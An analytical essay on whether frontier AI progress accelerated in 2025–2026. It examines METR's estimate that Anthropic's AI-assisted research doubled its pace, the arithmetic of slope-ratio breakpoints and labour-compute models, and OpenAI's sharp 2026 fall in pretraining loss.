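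These results count against a general slowdown in 2026, but not necessarily against the idea that reasoning training gave a temporary boost. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining errors began falling much faster in 2026. Gains from pretraining may have replaced fading gains from reasoning training without changing the overall trend. To test this, researchers would need to know how much each company spent on reasoning training and what it gained, which the companies don't publish.

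Companies may also have gotten the boost at different times, which would keep the industry's best scores rising for longer than any one company's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, so Anthropic may have had the same speedup about a year after OpenAI.

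## Anthropic's faster progress in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's models started improving faster in 2024, but Anthropic's kept to a fairly steady trend until late 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above that trend. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. The search model described earlier allows for such a speedup if AI greatly increased the amount of research.

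### A model above the trend

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. In the system card for Mythos Preview (a document on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast.

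The result depended heavily on the breakpoint, the model at which the first line ends and the second begins. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. (Anthropic's text rounds the second figure to 4.3, while *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives it in full.)

A simplified example, with numbers close to Anthropic's, shows why the range is so wide. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the trend.

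| Months from breakpoint to new model | Expected gain | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |

The same 6 points look like a much greater acceleration over two months than over eight. All three ratios are well above 1, even though the example contains only a jump in level. Anthropic's ratios therefore showed that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but not that progress would stay faster. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the change would last.

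Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model precisely. Anthropic warned that another reasonable selection of tests could make the model look stronger or weaker.

### Human research and a larger model

Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people involved and confirmed that the AI models of the time, which were less capable, had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. External reviewers received more information, but the public doesn't know what the advance was or which stage of training it improved.

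Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored close to it. Anthropic (2026) judged in its May system card for Opus 4.8 that this model did not go beyond Mythos Preview either. If a new training method had improved all of Anthropic's models equally, these later ones should have benefited too.

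A larger model would explain this pattern, because a trend based on smaller models would underestimate what Mythos Preview could do. Mythos is a new family of models above Opus, and dprkay treats it as Anthropic's largest. But Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes or training compute, and a new method that works better at larger scale could also have helped Mythos more than Opus. Size and method may both have contributed. Either way, the jump was modest, since 5.8 points is less than five months of progress at the old rate.

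### METR's assessment

METR had much better access than other outsiders when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

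METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

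At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case the true acceleration is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

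An acceleration of this size could in principle be ordinary variation. By Farmer and Lafond's figures for other technologies, a year at double the usual pace happens about once every seven to nine years. Anthropic considered its earlier trend steady enough to reveal a real departure, but that trend is based on only a few record-setting models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it was very uncertain about this. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR's account is compatible with Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was discussing research done before April and METR was describing October. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant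 contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

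The most important missing evidence about mature technologies is a breakdown of Anthropic's gains by training stage. The AECI measures the finished model, so it can't show whether Anthropic improved pretraining, the oldest stage, or made most of its gains in newer ones.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so the difference between "almost twice" and "twice" mattered in practice. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's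 early warning threshold. Anthropic still didn't declare the threshold crossed when it released its next model in November, a decision that Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Estimates this uncertain can't really settle whether the speedup is above or below 2.

### One jump or a lasting change

METR's chart shows the AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies an old rate of about 15. Using these rounded figures, we can calculate how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be under three explanations:

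| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of 6 points in April | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 7 | 14 | 20 |

In April the three explanations were almost impossible to tell apart. By October, the single-jump explanation predicted a much lower score than the other two. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos is a defensible reading of the public models alone, but not when METR's data on unreleased models are included.

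A jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out. dprkay found that a slope of 1.63 times the old one fitted well, and also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview appeared. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their discoveries take more time to reach a finished model. With this delay, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

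The smaller models' scores may have risen partly because they were catching up with Mythos. When dprkay left out the Mythos family, the trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos trend. The two trends can't continue for long without crossing. Anthropic may have closed the gap by distilling Mythos into its smaller models.

The released models point to continued fast progress. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as in line with current trends. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later about 1.7 times in a Haiku card. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

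Before the release, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR relied mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It had also included an early version of the model in its assessment of Anthropic, so this judgment does not independently confirm the 1.9 estimate. Fable 5.2's record on Epoch's index is more independent because Epoch uses a different set of benchmarks.

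### Reasoning training that paid off later

The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist compares the companies' trends on the public ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been progressing slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so it was slightly faster again after both, and it eventually caught up.

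nostalgebraist asks why the second acceleration should need a new explanation. Nobody credits the first one to AI assistance, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If reasoning training had doubled the pace at both companies and AI assistance had then doubled it again, at least one of them should be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each seems to have sped up once. Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later.

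METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because compute for reasoning training can grow much faster than total training compute while it is still a small share of the total.

The timing counts partly against this explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the period of faster progress that METR measured. If this explanation is right, the gains must have come from doing this training on a larger scale, or doing it better, rather than from starting it.

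OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also use AI heavily. According to OpenAI figures cited by dprkay, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of AI a day in August 2026. If such assistance can nearly double the pace of progress, OpenAI's ECI trend should have steepened a second time. It hasn't clearly done so, which supports nostalgebraist's view. But AI assistance, like the faster pretraining of 2026, might only have made up for fading gains from reasoning training.

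Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If that was the main cause at Anthropic, its progress should slow once it can no longer increase the share of compute it spends on reinforcement learning. dprkay suspects the share is already very high. If AI assistance was the main cause, the pace could hold or rise as the assistants improve. The expected pace under the two explanations is similar for 2026 but differs for 2027.

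### More computing power for research

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But a company also uses compute for the many smaller experiments that test new ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this research compute probably grew faster and caused much of the acceleration.

Tadepalli uses a formula of a type that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

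progress in methods = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

All three quantities are relative to their normal levels, and labour includes work done by AI. In this formula, the value of an extra chip is proportional to (labour / research compute)^0.55. If AI triples labour, each extra chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until research compute has also tripled. Progress in methods then triples too, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute.

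Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI, attributing 44% of the acceleration directly to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes. For an overall acceleration of 1.9 times, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.33 for AI, 1.26 for research compute and 1.14 for everything else.

Anthropic's employees gave some support for this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, cites one researcher who said that people could now try ten ideas at once and see which worked. Another said that ideas and compute, rather than writing code, now limited the work. Anthropic could probably afford more chips as well. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

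The weak point is the assumption that chips cost the same however many the company uses. Research, training and paying customers all draw on a limited supply, so each additional chip probably costs more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the combined effect would reach 80% if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three measures that Anthropic wants to make public, and a few years of such data could settle much of this question.

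AI may also have contributed indirectly, if Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. In that case, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. METR's 80% could then be right as an estimate of how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI, even if AI's direct share were 44%. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, they are a separate cause of the acceleration.

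Davidson argues that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through more labour without running short of compute, and that this is evidence against economists who expect the need for experiments to limit research severely. That inference is much weaker if research compute grew at the same time.

Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's number of capability researchers grew by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic was presumably also hiring before October 2025, so hiring can explain faster progress only if the pace of hiring increased or the new researchers were unusually good.

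### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI assistance has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to double overall progress. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute depends on both training compute and methods, so the two have to be separated first. Say a company normally makes 2 units of progress a year on a logarithmic scale, 1 from larger training runs and 1 from better methods. To make 4 units while training runs still contribute 1, it needs 3 from methods, three times as much as usual. If methods normally contribute two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

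The second step is to separate labour from research compute. Cotra assumes they are about equally important:

progress in methods = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute stays on its normal path, doubling the speed of progress in methods takes four times the labour (2²), and tripling it takes nine times (3²).

The third step is the low-hanging fruit argument. Normally a company hires more people and buys more chips each year, which compensates for ideas becoming harder to find. When research speeds up, the company uses up the easier ideas sooner, but its human workforce still grows at the old rate. We can add this to the formula by dividing by difficulty:

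progress in methods = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5 / difficulty

Suppose AI makes labour 6.25 times as productive, so methods improve 2.5 times as fast. After some months, the extra discoveries have made the next improvement 25% harder to find than it would have been at the old pace. To keep the new speed, labour has to rise by another factor of 1.25², or 1.56, to about 9.8 times the normal level. Cotra's rough estimate is that Anthropic now needs a labour speedup of about 10 times, though it could be much more or less.

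If AI assistance made researchers faster once and then stopped improving, the rate of progress would rise, then gradually return to its old level as ideas became harder to find. AI would end up ahead of its old trend but would improve no faster than before. Progress would stay faster only if the assistance kept getting better or some other input grew faster.

Staff reports give figures in the right range. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. By November, according to Cotra, informal reports put the effect of internal models at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge their own speedup accurately.

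Anthropic's calculation in April was also much less favourable than Cotra's. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40 times instead of 10. The gap can be explained by how much labour matters in the formula. The table keeps research compute on its normal path, assumes that methods normally contribute half of overall progress, and ignores rising difficulty:

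| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double overall progress | Overall progress with 12 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 9 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.55 (Tadepalli) | 7.4 times | 2.5 times |

An exponent of about 0.3 would reproduce Anthropic's estimate. With that exponent, even a true 12-fold speedup of labour would not double progress without some other cause. If research compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli thinks, tripling both would be enough in any model whose two exponents add up to 1. The staff reports would then either be too high or describe tasks that matter less to progress.

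More objective measures also have problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

METR has instead run a controlled pilot experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had released the two models about four months apart. If AI assistance improved this quickly across all of Anthropic's research, it could more than offset the rising difficulty in the example above.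 But AI helps most with work whose results are easy to measure, such as making a script run faster.

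## OpenAI's pretraining in 2026: a sudden improvement in an old method

Anthropic's index covers all stages of training together, but OpenAI has published figures for pretraining alone. They show almost no progress from early 2023 to late 2025, followed by a steep improvement in 2026.

### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pretraining but none of the later stages. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The approximate values for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The later values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table's last column gives the finished models' scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI.

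| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A model with a loss of 0.904 gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, measured as a geometric mean. At a loss of 0.761, that probability is about 47%.

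Don't Worry About the Vase describes some of the models between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, whose first version Epoch AI dates to 5 February 2026. The later GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

### What the sevenfold figure depends on

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the released models' losses. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend. Over the nine months to November, the steeper line falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

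However, the old rate doesn't describe those years well. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than the first line falls between late 2022 and February 2026. Apart from GPT-4.5, it then hardly changed for nearly three years before falling quickly again. The factor of seven compares this recent improvement with an average of the early step and the pause. Over the whole period from November 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, and the recent rate is 2.7 times that.

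The chart covers 13 models, but OpenAI probably did fewer pretraining runs than that. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's is almost identical, so all three probably share a base model or use close variants of one. The flat part of the curve may reflect how rarely OpenAI introduced a new base model rather than how good a base model it could have trained.

Release dates can also distort the apparent rate of progress, because the delay between pretraining and release can change. If a company finishes pretraining two models twelve months apart, but releases the first after nine months and the second after three, the releases are six months apart and progress looks twice as fast as it was. OpenAI's chart doesn't show when each pretraining run ended. A shorter delay could have made the change in slope look sharper, but the loss would still have fallen by the same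 amount.

METR left the unreleased internal model out of its fit. That model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about two months of progress at the new rate. If OpenAI releases it two months or more after GPT-6.2 Astra, the model will not be evidence of further acceleration.

### Whether the measurement created the jump

OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer system has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer. A longer token contains more information and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model understands the text equally well. If a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens in the old system and 950 in the new one, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 in the old system, a clear improvement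 on GPT-4. Without a correction, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later improvement look more sudden. It could not have caused the fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again, this time to shorter ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small, which makes each value a less reliable measure of how well a model predicts code in general. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them similarly, and the differences between models are more reliable than the individual values.

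Ord's objection that newer models train on more code is more serious. Ivanov's tests on open models weaken it but don't rule it out, and Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from deciding how much code to include. If the 2026 models trained on more code, they did get better at predicting code, but the chart would overstate how much they improved at predicting other text.

Technical choices late in pretraining can also change the loss. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan lists several ways to raise the loss without making the finished model worse, such as reducing the learning rate differently at the end. If OpenAI made such choices for its older models but not its newer ones, part of the apparent improvement would not be real.

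Measurement probably doesn't explain most of the fall in loss, since OpenAI's models also improved elsewhere. overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reasoning training must have contributed to those results too, so they can't be used to confirm how much pretraining improved.

### The supposed wall of 2024

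In late 2024, many people in the industry thought pretraining had run out of easy gains. The best-known argument was that data was limited. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. Others pointed to large training runs with disappointing results, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm their view a few months later. Meanwhile, reasoning training was producing much larger gains for the same money.

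The argument about data assumed that companies needed more text and could not make much better use of what they had. Patel and Han found a twelvefold gain from better data, though only in small training runs. That gain probably came largely from selecting and filtering text, which companies can still do when new web pages are scarce.

GPT-4.5 looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. Its loss of 0.876 was clearly lower than that of any earlier OpenAI model, and OpenAI didn't clearly improve on it until after GPT-5.5. It disappointed people largely because they compared it with reasoning models such as o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI despite having a worse base model. In 2025 OpenAI had good reason to spend its next dollar on reasoning training instead of pretraining, but that doesn't mean pretraining had reached a limit.

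The loss of OpenAI's products barely changed for almost three years, so people who thought pretraining had stalled were right about those products. But they were wrong to infer that the method was exhausted, and any who expected AI progress as a whole to slow were also wrong. Todd notes that the faster trend on Epoch's index began in 2024, just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

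### Two years of research in one model

gw's explanation starts from this pause. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining around March 2026, in a model known internally as Spud. It applied two years of ordinary human research at once, then used spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. CPLEX made its largest gain in a similar way in 1998. gw considers it a mistake that METR's analysis left this explanation out.

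gw describes OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining as common knowledge. The loss figures mostly agree, with GPT-4.5 as a partial exception. OpenAI did train that model with about ten times as much compute, and its loss did improve. What OpenAI failed to do was make a larger base model good and cheap enough to replace GPT-4o's in its main products.

Public statements by OpenAI also support the idea of a two-year backlog. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Brockman called GPT-5.5 the end of a two-year research effort and, in many ways, a beginning, so Spud was probably the internal name for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as the result of years of research and "big bets" on pretraining,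 reinforcement learning and alignment.

Such statements are weak evidence. Almost any new model draws on several years of research, and a company has reason to emphasize this at a launch. They would be more convincing if OpenAI listed the improvements in Spud and when it discovered each one.

Pachocki's forecast when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 may be better evidence. According to The Decoder, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect significant improvements soon and extremely significant ones in the medium term. The forecast came before most of the fall in loss. Either Pachocki guessed well or OpenAI already had most of the improvements in development, as gw's explanation implies. Similarly, people who knew the sequencing machines then in laboratories were well placed to predict the sudden fall in sequencing costs.

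The timing fits less well, because GPT-5.3 came out in early February, before gw's date for Spud, and already had a lower loss than its predecessors. OpenAI may have used some of the stored-up improvements in GPT-5.3 first, but that would mean they didn't all arrive at once.

A larger problem is that GPT-5.5 only matched the loss of GPT-4.5, a model more than a year older. By November OpenAI's loss had fallen about 0.14 below that of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2, and roughly four-fifths of that drop came after GPT-5.5. If Spud was GPT-5.5, the model that supposedly contained the backlog accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

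This doesn't refute gw's account, which includes further scaling after Spud. OpenAI may also have used the two years of research mainly to make the model cheaper. If GPT-5.5 reached GPT-4.5's loss with far less compute, that would be a large advance in method even though the loss curve doesn't show it. OpenAI could then have applied the better method to larger runs.

gw also checks whether there was time for these runs. From labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model with the same pretraining, was behind one of OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs. That would put five to six months between the pretraining of Spud and that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates suggest that a company's largest pretraining runs take three to four months, so OpenAI could have fitted in one such run after Spud, or several that overlapped. The schedule is feasible, but gw inferred most of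 the dates.

### How much compute the improvement would have taken

gw's account also requires enough spare computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, states that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. But it doesn't give a figure or say how much went to pretraining.

The "overhang" was probably computing power in use for other work, such as reasoning training, that OpenAI could switch to pretraining once it had a recipe worth scaling. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power that OpenAI devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in one week. OpenAI found that increased use for other models offset about 85% of the reduction, which suggests that the company can redirect computing power quickly.

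GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much it would have needed. With about ten times the compute of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.034 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's is another 0.115 lower. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 0.034, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from GPT-4.5's would take

10^(0.115 / 0.034) ≈ 2,400

times as much compute. Rounding in GPT-4's published value alone could make this anything from about 900 to 9,000. A scaling law would give a higher figure, because each tenfold increase cuts the loss by less than the last.

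OpenAI very probably did not enlarge its training runs by a factor of 2,400 in 21 months. If it enlarged them by a factor of 30, better methods and data would have to provide the remaining factor of 80. Two years of progress at the normal rate of 3 to 4 times a year would provide only a factor of 9 to 16.

But GPT-4.5 may be a poor basis for this estimate. If its pretraining went badly, or its training data contained relatively little code, a tenfold increase in compute was worth more than 0.034. If it was worth 0.05, the same calculation gives a factor of about 200 instead of 2,400. A 30-fold increase in compute would then leave a factor of about 7 for methods and data, which is less than two years of normal progress. So larger training runs alone almost certainly didn't cause the jump, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI needed unusually good new methods or just two years of ordinary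 ones. To narrow this down, they would need the chart Raschka asks for, with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates.

The pause could have made the backlog more valuable, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. If OpenAI kept its main runs at about the same size for two years, it would have gained little from any such methods it found then. Once it started training larger models, it would have gained from all of them together. Three methods like the one in Davidson's invented example, each saving a factor of 4 in compute at large scale, could together save a factor of up to 64, though combined gains usually fall short of the product.

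### How much AI agents helped

METR thinks that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and it may have done the same for OpenAI's pretraining. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used AI agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay. The agents' total working time first exceeded that of the human researchers in June, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

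AI assistance probably did not cause the first improvements. Research for a model released in February, or one that finished pretraining around March, took place mostly in 2025, before the median researcher relied much on agents. Agents could have helped much more with GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model, which account for most of the fall in loss.

Their effect was probably still limited. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, 3.1 days of agent work for every human day would raise total labour by a factor of 4.1. By the formula that Cotra used for Anthropic, methods would then improve about twice as fast if research compute stayed on its normal path. An agent's day may be worth more or less than a human one, but labour would have to grow 49-fold to make methods improve seven times as fast. (The loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that methods improved by the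 same factor, since larger training runs contributed too.)

The agents' work also suggests that they play a supporting role. OpenAI reports increases in research code, technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remains a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

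Researchers were contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. That number rose as researchers adopted Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but OpenAI notes that compute grew at the same time. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The number also doesn't measure how many experiments improved pretraining. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

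Pachocki's forecast also makes it less likely that AI had already produced a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining in 2026. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks such a burst could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries.

### Anthropic's loss curve

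If OpenAI's improvement came from a backlog of its own, other companies' losses should not have followed the same pattern. The figures that Anthropic published in December allow a partial check. Anthropic used a different text from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
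| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell overall while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which is further evidence against a general wall. But Anthropic's loss also stopped falling between June 2024 and February 2025, so a researcher who could see both companies' curves in late 2024 would have had some reason for pessimism.

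Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November. This overstates the acceleration somewhat, because Anthropic had not yet released the November model, and its best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237. If Anthropic's improvement began before April 2026, these calculations could miss part of it. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before.

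This comparison favours gw's explanation for most of the contrast between the two companies, because Anthropic had no comparable pause and its curve has no comparable sharp bend. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the faster fall at Anthropic. If that acceleration is real, both companies may also have benefited from something they shared, such as AI assistance, better training data or new chips.

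Anthropic's figures also suggest that lower losses don't require enormous training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that better algorithms had become the main source of capability gains. This point supported Anthropic's argument at the time that laws should not rely on compute alone to identify dangerous models, but the 10^26 FLOP limit is specific enough for auditors to check. The limit doesn't show how much larger the runs were than earlier ones, and OpenAI may have relied more on compute.

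### Why the capability indexes didn't jump

If base models suddenly improved this much, we might expect the finished models to improve faster too, but METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own capability index. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. The ECI score of OpenAI's best model rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both intervals, although the second ends soon after the change in loss.

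Anthropic's index covers a longer period. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.002, but its score on the index rose by 22 points in eleven months, or 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27.4 points in nineteen months, or about 17 points a year. By this measure, OpenAI's finished models improved faster when pretraining barely improved.

On 5 December, Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues suggested a possible explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think a model's results depend on both the quality of its base model and how well it uses a large number of output tokens, for instance to reason step by step. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025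 and more from pretraining in 2026, the loss would show a corner and the indexes would not.

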